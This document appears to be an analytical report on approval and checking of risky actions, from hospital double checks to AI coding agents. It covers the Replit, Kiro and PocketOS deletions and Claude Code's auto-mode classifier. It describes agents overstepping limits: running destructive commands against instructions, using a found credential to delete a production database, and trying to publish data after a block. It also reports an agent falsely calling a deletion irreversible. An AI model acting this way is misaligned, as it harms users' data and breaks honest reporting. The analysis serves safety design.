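Shared responsibility can also make both people less careful, since each assumes that the other will catch a mistake. A junior nurse may not want to correct a senior one. Anyone who checks dozens of correct doses in a day comes to expect the next one to be correct. Staff at a cancer center in Singapore found that their compulsory double check had become a "ritualistic chant", and the center dropped it after an attempt to restore independent checking failed. Staff reported six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year afterwards. The numbers are too small, and too dependent on voluntary reports, to show that dropping the check was safe.

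Under tiered approval, a hospital could instead reserve the second check for high-alert drugs, those most likely to cause serious harm. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units for newborn babies. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that checked every drug. This is weak evidence against selective checking, because units with no double check did not report significantly more errors than units that checked everything. If the second check were preventing the errors, the units without one should have done worst. The units that check selectively may be better at noticing and reporting mistakes, or may treat sicker babies.

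The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organization that works to prevent medication errors, replied to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. The institute agrees that good studies are lacking but thinks hospitals should still use independent double checks judiciously. Its position is reasonable for a few drugs. We can't learn much about a rare tenfold overdose from studies of common errors, and a check that prevents one death from such an overdose in a year would hardly change an error rate that counts every small departure from instructions. But this argument supports independent checks of a few doses, not the primed checks of many doses that most hospitals' rules produce.

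### When a second person helps

A second person helps protect against malice when the action requires that person's own deliberate step and the first person can't choose who it will be. A launch officer decodes the order before turning a key, so he has his own reason to act. An approver who agrees to whatever a trusted colleague sends will also approve a theft. Rotating approvers at random makes it harder for a dishonest employee to find a willing or careless one.

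To catch errors, the second person should work out an answer before seeing the first person's. In a hospital, the second nurse could calculate the dose from the child's weight and the prescription, and write it down before looking at the syringe. In a bank, the second employee would state how much money should leave before seeing the first employee's figure. If the answers differ, someone has made a mistake, and nobody has to overcome politeness to point it out. The same reasoning applies when an organization uses a second AI model as a reviewer, or when the EU requires two people to confirm a biometric identification separately.

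Two people who work separately can still make the same mistake if both start from the same wrong document. If a doctor prescribes a child ten times the right dose, two nurses who compare the syringe with the prescription will both find that it matches. At least one of them should check the dose against something else, such as the usual dose for the child's weight.

Truly independent checks take time, so an organization can do them for only a small share of its actions. At the Sydney hospital, policy required a double check for about 1,250 doses a day. If the hospital kept the requirement for only the most dangerous tenth and nurses spent twice as long on each check, the second nurses would spend a total of about 27 hours a day on checks instead of 133. The hospital would have to choose that tenth by how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could reverse it in time. Checking a drug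 that has a quick antidote is less urgent than checking one that doesn't.

A machine will usually do a plain comparison better than a second person, who may get bored or defer to a senior colleague. One of the studies in Koyama and colleagues' review counted errors that staff made in 12 small American hospitals. Nine of 10 errors reached the patient when two nurses had checked, 16 of 23 when one had, and four of 12 when the nurse scanned a bar code. These numbers are far too small to rank the methods, and nurses sometimes find ways around a scanner. But a scanner compares the drug with the patient in the same way each time, however many earlier matches were correct, and it frees the second nurse for doses that need judgment.

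## AI coding agents that deleted production systems

An AI coding agent writes software and runs the commands that install and repair it. It can run commands that nobody has read yet, whereas in a bank or a hospital a colleague has at least a few seconds to look at an action before someone carries it out. Between July 2025 and April 2026, three such agents deleted all or part of a production system, the live system that customers use. In each case, an existing rule should have stopped the agent or made it wait.

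### Replit, July 2025

Replit's service lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had spent nine days building one when the agent deleted the app's production database. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

The preview and live versions of the app used the same database, but Lemkin thought the preview had its own, so that a mistake there could only damage a copy. He also thought he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had told the agent so repeatedly, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran destructive commands anyway, after some of its database queries returned no results.

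The agent then told him that the deletion was permanent. In his July 18 post, reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but that "the rollback did work". Both LatestLY and Fortune (2025) report that he got the data back, though Fortune describes the recovery as manual. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, stated that a rollback included database changes. Neon, which hosted the databases, describes the feature as restoring code and data together with one click. SaaStr says the agent got this wrong because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

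The deletion was therefore reversible, although the agent described it as irreversible. This mistake is less familiar than calling an irreversible deletion reversible, but it can also lose data, because a user who believes the agent may stop looking for a backup that will soon expire. Anyone who needs to know whether a deletion is reversible should check the system that stores the backups rather than rely on the agent.

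Deleting live records should have required Lemkin's approval, and during a freeze the command should not have run at all. But the freeze consisted only of messages to an agent that could still write to the database. SaaStr complains that nobody could enforce a freeze on Replit.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

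According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read live data only from a read-only copy. It can change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit puts its approval step at that point. It flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy of the live database converted to the new structure, and goes ahead only if the user approves.

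Replit users can still lose data when they publish an app. If the agent has renamed a column in the development database, Replit asks whether the change is a rename, and a user who doesn't confirm it loses the column's data. People who build apps by describing them may not understand the question, because they may not know what a column is.

The fallback is Replit's point-in-time recovery, which can return the production database to any second in the previous seven days by default. Like GitLab's restoration, it discards any data saved after that moment. Replit users can then restore to an earlier point but not a later one, so the restoration also needs care.

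### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that AWS launched in July 2025. In mid-December, AWS engineers let it change a system that customers use to see their spending. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cites four people familiar with the matter, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the servers and settings a program runs on), and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

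Deleting and recreating an environment is a normal repair if engineers have a complete description from which a tool can rebuild it. This environment could apparently be rebuilt, since the service came back and neither the newspaper nor Amazon mentions lost data. But the interruption lasted 13 hours, which is too long for the deletion to count as reversible in the sense used here. The same plan applied to a payment system would have done far more harm.

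Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who operated them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that they normally would. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Kiro's request is a different safeguard from a second person's approval, because it goes to the engineer who assigned the task and may already think the plan is sensible. A colleague might have asked how long the rebuilding would take.

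In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It called the disruption "extremely limited", saying it affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon also said the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand.

The two accounts are mostly compatible, since the misconfigured access made the deletion possible and the agent's plan led to it. Amazon does not deny in its post that Kiro deleted the environment. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted it, but might have been less likely to. Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

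They disagree more about a second, earlier incident, which three employees linked to another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. Amazon first told the Financial Times that user error had caused both incidents and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its post, Amazon then called the claim that a second incident had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident was internal. A senior AWS employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

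Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". It does not say whether a colleague reviews each change to a live system or only each grant of access. Reviewing grants of access would address the cause Amazon gives and take reviewers much less time than reading every command.

### Does Amazon require sign-off for AI-assisted changes?

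In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours after what the company called an erroneous software deployment. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff to attend a meeting on recent outages. His briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their features, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note also said that engineers below senior level need a more senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

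Accounts differ on whether this rule was new. SoylentNews (2026) quotes a version in which engineers "will now require" sign-off, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the requirement as new. Amazon says reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) cites the Financial Times' finding that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted from the document before the meeting.

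Amazon denies only that it introduced *new* requirements, so Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped, or described something that some teams already did. There is not enough evidence to cite the sign-off as a company-wide policy in force.

Requiring senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes would also be a poor way to choose an approval tier. Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, so the rule would cover a large share of all changes, most of them harmless. If ten junior engineers each made five such changes a day and each change took ten minutes to review, one senior engineer would spend more than eight hours a day reviewing them. The rule might have missed the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool, because that incident involved no AI-written code to sign off on.

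Treadwell also told staff of temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 systems that can directly affect customers, according to NDTV, which cites *Business Insider*. This measure sorts changes by the harm they can do. A bad change to one of these systems can stop sales whether a person or an agent wrote it.

Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that the company has also changed how it judges engineers, revising the guidelines for their roles in November to stress results for customers over how much AI they use. This is not an approval rule, but it gives engineers less reason to hand an agent an unsuitable task.

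### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with the hosting company Railway on a volume, a disk that customers rent over the internet. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, he writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that serves as a program's password, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send Railway a single request, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

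| | What the agent or Crane assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The volume | Deleting it would affect only staging | It held the production data |
| The token | It was for adding and removing web domains | It gave access to everything in the account |
| The backups | They would survive the loss of the data | Railway kept them on the same volume |

The first assumption comes from the agent's explanation, which Crane requested afterwards. The agent wrote that it had guessed and had not checked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what led to the command. The explanation is consistent with the task, though, which concerned only staging.

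Crane claims that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contradicts him. Railway already had tokens restricted to one workspace, project or environment, but Abdelwahab admits that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest token. A token restricted to staging should have stopped this deletion. A restricted token for the production project could still have allowed deletion, because the restrictions limit where a token works, not what it can do there.

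An irreversible deletion of customers' records should have needed approval from someone who knew what the volume contained. Railway's website came close to this by asking for confirmation and then waiting 48 hours before deleting. But the agent used Railway's API, which lets programs send requests to Railway directly, and the API let anyone with a valid token delete a volume immediately, without confirmation.

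People could make the same mistake. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asks for help after deleting the wrong volume on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replies that the API deletes volumes immediately and permanently.

### How much of PocketOS's data came back

Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers had lost every reservation made since. Accounts that rely only on this post report three months of lost data.

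On April 27, Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab reports that the customer is running again "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Railway probably restored the data from the disaster backups it keeps at another site. No outsider seems to have checked that every record was restored, but Crane, who had publicly accused Railway, would have had good reason to object if many were missing.

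A full recovery three days later did not undo the damage. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The recovered database can't have contained anything the firms entered after Friday's deletion, so somebody would have had to merge it with the newer records.

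For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Someone asked to approve the deletion beforehand would have known even less. An approver should treat a deletion as irreversible when nobody can say in advance how to undo it, even if recovery later succeeds.

### Why the written rule did not act as a gate

The agent was working under written instructions against this sort of action. One, which it quoted afterwards, was "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. The request to Railway was not a command to git, a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover it, though its purpose clearly did. Another rule was never to guess.

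An instruction like this is part of the text the model receives with its task. It makes some actions less likely, but nothing checks an action against the instruction before the surrounding software runs it. A gate is a separate step, after the model produces an action and before the software runs it, where a person or program can refuse. Railway's API was such a step, but it checked only whether the token was valid, which it was.

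Even a model that nearly always obeys will sometimes fail at scale. Suppose that 100 times a day, deleting something looks like an easy fix to a company's agents, and they follow the rule against it 999 times in 1,000. Over 250 working days, they would make 25 forbidden deletions.

The rule also depends on the agent recognizing that it applies. An agent that treats a volume as a disposable part of staging has little reason to consider deleting it destructive. Writing the rule in capital letters doesn't solve this problem, and capital letters didn't help Lemkin.

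Software that enforces a rule can fail too. Crane describes a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in the mode that is supposed to restrict the agent. Engineers can find and fix a bug like that and test the fix, but no one can make a model follow a written instruction every time.

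Asking Crane's permission might not have worked either. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so he might have approved it if the agent had described it as a staging volume. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. But an agent can also type a name. A message from Railway to Crane's phone would be better, provided Railway wrote it from its own records, for example by stating that a running production database was using the volume.

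### What Railway changed

Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested through its API, and customers can undo it during that time. It also delays deleting the backups. Abdelwahab promises to review how customers create tokens, so that they can see how much access each one gives.

He does not mention adding a confirmation step to the API. Customers' scripts use the API to delete things they no longer need, and those scripts would stop working if they had to wait for a person to answer. If deletions are delayed instead, the scripts run as before, and nobody has to act unless a deletion was a mistake.

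Railway also recommends that agents connect through a server it built for them. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens expire quickly and aren't stored in a file on the user's computer. Abdelwahab claims that an agent limited to this server's fixed set of tools can't "go rogue". That is too strong, because an agent with access to a production project and a deletion tool could still delete the wrong thing.

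### What access limits, delayed deletion and separate backups do that approval does not

An approver has to predict whether an action is a mistake, usually from a short description and often in a hurry. Access limits, delayed deletion and separate backups don't depend on that prediction, though each would have helped in different ways in these three incidents.

| Incident | Narrower access | Delayed deletion | Separate backup |
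|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Would have kept the agent out of the live data | Would have helped only if it covered deletions inside the database | A saved version did restore the data |
| Kiro | Would have stopped the agent or made it ask | Might have shortened the 13 hours, if engineers could switch the old environment back on | Little use, because the reported harm was the interruption |
| PocketOS | Would have made the token useless for deleting volumes | Would have let Crane undo the deletion the same afternoon | Apparently did restore the data, three days later |

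An access limit works even if neither the agent nor its user sees the danger. In all three incidents the agent had more access than its task needed. But someone has to set the limit correctly, and an overly broad permission causes no trouble until something misuses it. A company can test for this by putting a worthless file in the production system and trying to delete it from the agent's account. If the deletion succeeds, the account has too much access.

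A delay lets people judge an action by its effects. Crane noticed the loss quickly enough to contact Railway within ten minutes, whereas an approver reading the request beforehand might have seen nothing wrong. In the earlier example of dropped database columns, a $100 review was worthwhile because it saved $250 on average. If a delay lets people undo 95% of the mistakes at little cost, the same review saves only $12.50, so the company can let the agent delete things without asking.

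A deletion delay helps only if it is long enough for someone to notice the mistake. Railway waits 48 hours, so a volume deleted on Friday at 5 p.m. is gone by 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone who works only on weekdays would notice. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, and AWS makes customers wait at least seven days to delete an encryption key. Railway's delay also applies only to whole volumes, so it would not stop an agent from connecting to a database and emptying its tables, which takes effect immediately.

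Separate backups can repair mistakes that somebody approved as well as those that nobody foresaw. They have to be recent, and the agent must not be able to delete them, since a token that can delete both the data and its backups can turn one error into a permanent loss. With daily backups stored elsewhere, Crane could have lost at most a day of bookings instead of having to restore a three-month-old copy.

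These protections don't help when an agent emails a customer list to a stranger or pays the wrong supplier, so such actions still need approval in advance. So do changes that weaken the protections, such as deleting a backup, shortening a delay or giving an agent a broader token. Such changes are rare enough for a person to review each one carefully. Replit, for example, lets users turn off point-in-time recovery, and that change deserves closer review than most of the deletions that recovery could reverse.

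## Permission prompts and automatic review in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. At first, it asked for the user's approval by default before writing any file or running any shell command (an instruction typed at the computer's command line). An action an agent takes through a tool is a tool call, and a request for a person to approve one is a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers had to answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day and approved 97% of them.

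Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they are asked to approve many mostly harmless actions.

Anthropic's remedy is auto mode, in which a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews the riskier tool calls instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as an optional preview. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on most subscriptions. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

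### How Claude Code sorts tool calls

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers.

| Tool call | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files, and specific commands the user has allowed in advance | Runs at once |
| Creating or editing files inside the project | Runs at once, because the user can review the edits through version control |
| Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project | The classifier allows or blocks it |

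The second tier applies the idea of reversibility directly. A developer who dislikes an edit can undo it with git or another version control program. But git can only restore work that someone has saved in it, so Claude Code checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and gives the classifier the result.

The light tier's safety also depends on the version history. In Claude Code, the classifier reviews edits to git's own folder, even if the user has written a rule allowing them. Its default rules also block force pushes, which overwrite the shared copy of a project's history and can erase colleagues' work.

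A user's advance permission can undermine the tiers if it is too broad. A rule that lets Claude run any Python program lets it do almost anything, so auto mode suspends such rules but keeps narrow ones, such as one for running a project's tests.

Anthropic's configuration guide describes the third tier as blocking "anything irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". The default list includes production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and the destruction of files that existed before the session. Two rules on the list fit the PocketOS deletion closely. One stops an agent from searching for other credentials when its own don't work, and the other stops it from deleting a data store that it didn't create and the user didn't name. The agent may still delete jobs it started earlier in the session.

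Anthropic has moved some actions between tiers. The engineering report listed pushing changes directly to a project's main branch among the actions to block, but the current documentation allows it by default. A developer can undo such a push through version control, but if it automatically updates a live website, customers may see the mistake first. Anthropic partly addresses this by having the classifier check pushes to branches whose names suggest deployment, such as "production", but the classifier can't recognize every deployment branch by name.

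### The classifier's two stages

The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no judgment and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the tool call, the call runs. If not, the second stage reviews the same text, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. These cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

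| | Ordinary tool calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms and lets through about five more of the 52 dangerous actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic measured these rates with an earlier classifier model, so current rates may differ.

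Suppose one tool call in 1,000 is an overreach. Of 10,000 calls, the first stage alone would block about nine of the ten overreaches and 850 harmless calls. A person asked about every block would again be approving mostly harmless actions. Both stages together would block about eight overreaches and 40 harmless calls. Five out of six blocks would still be false alarms, so it matters that a block usually doesn't stop the task. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for the block, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

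The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the tool calls, apart from simple lookups such as file reads. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations of its own actions, because Anthropic doesn't want the agent to argue for a bad command. It also doesn't receive tool results, since a web page or file could contain hostile text.

The classifier doesn't see Claude's messages or the tools' output, so if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent asks to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't check whether that job belongs to the user. But when Anthropic included them, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions. When Anthropic left out the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

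### When a person decides again

Auto mode pauses after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Claude Code then shows the user a permission prompt, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If no person is available, as in an automated run, the blocked action doesn't run. An action also doesn't run if the classifier fails to return a verdict.

Some deletion commands, such as one that would erase the user's whole home folder, bypass the classifier and ask the user directly for approval. In a terminal, the prompt counts down for two minutes, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers. Refusal is the right default when the user is away, because they can still delete the folder later.

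The classifier also treats a restriction in the user's messages, such as "don't push", as a reason to block. Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit consisted only of messages to the agent that was supposed to obey them. In auto mode, the classifier, a separate model, would check each command against the freeze. But if Claude Code drops the message when it shortens a long conversation, the restriction is lost. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule, which Claude Code enforces before it consults any model.

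An agent can also keep trying to finish its task after a block. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. The original upload was an ordinary action, but publishing the report could have disclosed it irreversibly, so the system has to review each new attempt separately.

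### Consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has asked for tidying but hasn't mentioned a force push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

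Better labels for irreversible actions wouldn't be enough to prevent these misses, because the right decision also depends on what the user meant, which the user may not have thought about. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, focused on this weakness by using tasks with deliberately ambiguous authorization.

Under the current rules, a user's message overrides a block only if it names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "Force-push this branch" is enough, but "you can force-push" isn't, because it doesn't specify the branch. The approval normally covers only that one action, much as approval for a standard change covers only the reviewed procedure. No message can override the rule against sending private data outside the organization, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the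 command personally.

### How many tool calls are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person who reviewed only irreversible calls would review eight of every thousand. The study also found that 73% of calls had some human involvement.

The figures come from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on the service other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic had Claude classify each call from the instructions and conversation that preceded it. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic's researchers did not read those conversations, but they checked the method on internal data where they could.

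These checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. Involvement also doesn't imply approval, since a person may have given the agent its task and then left. At least 27% of calls had nobody involved, and these could include all the irreversible ones. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), although long tasks give an agent more chances to make mistakes.

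The 0.8% figure is uncertain for different reasons. The sample counts each tool call separately, so a programming task with hundreds of small edits counts far more than a task with one payment. The researchers also couldn't tell real actions from tests. They judged each call alone, so they would have missed commitments that build up gradually, as Amazon's Marketplace did.

Even if the figure is right, a system still has to identify the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible. If it flags all of them but also 2% of the other calls, a reviewer would see about 28 requests per thousand calls instead of a thousand, and about 20 of the 28 would be unnecessary.

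The study also found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is a sensible way to supervise edits to a project, but it doesn't protect against an action like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

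### How carefully people answer prompts

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve nearly every command, just as a change advisory board may have good reasons to approve most major changes. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But a user may reject a plan because its design is clumsy, and tell Claude what to change, without having detected any danger.

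To measure detection directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

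| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' successes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The testers and the classifier were judging the same text, like two nurses checking a syringe against the same prescription.

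The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth 25 cents, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. By the break-even rule, asking is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than about $1,500 at the 17% catch rate, or more than $5,000 at the 5% rate.

The decline may partly reflect who reached the later prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who clicked quickly may have reached 50 prompts sooner. The classifier's rate didn't depend on session length.

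The 13.6% figure is probably too low for careful engineers. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not destroy anything of their own, so they had less reason to read the prompt than someone about to change their employer's live database. Anthropic designed the comparison, sells the product that did better and does not list the planted commands. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, which matters because a system that blocked everything would have caught 100%. Still, the gap is so large that correcting for these problems would more likely narrow it than reverse it for ordinary users who click through prompts all day.

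Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a fully reversible action on the user's own machine, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

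This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode. Those who approved by hand may have been working on more dangerous systems. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to serious harm overall. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

### What the prompt leaves out

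People may also approve dangerous commands because the prompt doesn't show what the commands do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the user the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it covers. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with a few reports involving both. In one case, approving a prompt to run a routine-looking setup program authorized whatever code the program contained.

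*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. A prompt with the line "these 14 files have no saved copy" would give the user something to decide. The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

The classifier has the same difficulty with hidden effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 programming tasks in which a careless approach causes harm. With auto mode, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no approval step. On 102 tasks with harmful behavior hidden inside an ordinary tool, the rates of harm were 62.7% and 71.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study used an agent and a classifier from other companies, and ran the agent without approval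 in different surrounding software, so its results are better evidence about the design of auto mode than about the product Anthropic ships.

In one task, the user asks the agent to update a database with a standard command. The command also deletes three tables, though this isn't visible in its text, and auto mode allowed it. Wu and colleagues built a system that first saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated environment, then runs the command there without network access and reports what changed. The system detected that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, restored the snapshot and explained why. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

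When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with their own system, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. Their system blocked 2% of the harmless versions of the second set, while auto mode blocked 3.9%. Wu and colleagues designed both the system and the second set of tasks, so other researchers should repeat the test. Still, the principle is sound, because making an action reversible before judging it lets the reviewer look at the result instead of guessing.

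This works only while the effects stay inside the snapshot. Railway deleted the PocketOS data on its own computers, so restoring a snapshot of the agent's environment would not have brought the data back. With the network switched off, the system would have recorded an attempted connection, and a reviewer would again have had to judge the request from its text.

### Production changes and OpenAI's Codex

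Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment, but a person who reviews one production change a day is in a different position from a tester answering a fiftieth prompt. The reviewer may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as which of two similarly named databases customers use. Anthropic hasn't measured how many mistakes such a reviewer catches.

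A team can enforce the advice with an "ask" rule, which makes Claude Code request approval for a given command even in auto mode. In the documented order of decisions, the first matching step determines the outcome, so the person's approval appears to replace the classifier's check. In that case, the rule improves safety only if the person catches more mistakes than the classifier would. A team that wants both checks could leave the command to the classifier and have a colleague approve the change before the agent starts. Ask rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same action written differently.

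OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on limiting where an agent can act. According to Wu and colleagues, Codex by default runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access, and its automatic reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the workspace. When Codex asks the user instead, they can approve the action once or grant broader permission for the session or longer. Codex also has a Full Access mode, which Anthropic tested alongside Claude Code's mode without permission prompts.

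These designs protect against different mistakes. If an agent runs a command that deletes a developer's unsaved work inside the project, Codex's reviewer would normally not check it, but Claude Code's classifier would. If an agent tries to send a file to an outside server, Codex's sandbox blocks the connection even if no reviewer flags it. Claude Code users can also turn on a sandbox, in which case the classifier decides which outside addresses each command may contact, and an approval covers only that command.

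## Labeling an agent's tools by whether their effects can be undone

Claude Code's classifier judges each risky tool call just before it runs. Another approach is to label every tool in advance by whether anyone can undo its effects, which gives people time to check the labels. Waghmare and Sufi propose five such labels, called Reversibility Classes. They also published a registry of labeled tools and a program that looks up a tool's class and requests approval if necessary.

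The registry covers tools that agents access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to other software. For example, a developer who wants agents to use a database can write an MCP server with separate tools for reading rows, changing them and creating tables.

### The five classes

| Class | Recovery | Example | Suggested approval |
|---|---|---|---|
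| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Reading rows from a database | None |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Making a git commit, which records changes in a project's history | None, but the agent notifies the user afterwards |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a bounded cost | Creating a database table | Approval, or a budget approved in advance |
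| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing git's staging area, which holds the changes chosen for the next commit | Approval for each action |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effects or make up for them | Changing rows in a database | Never without a person's explicit authorization |

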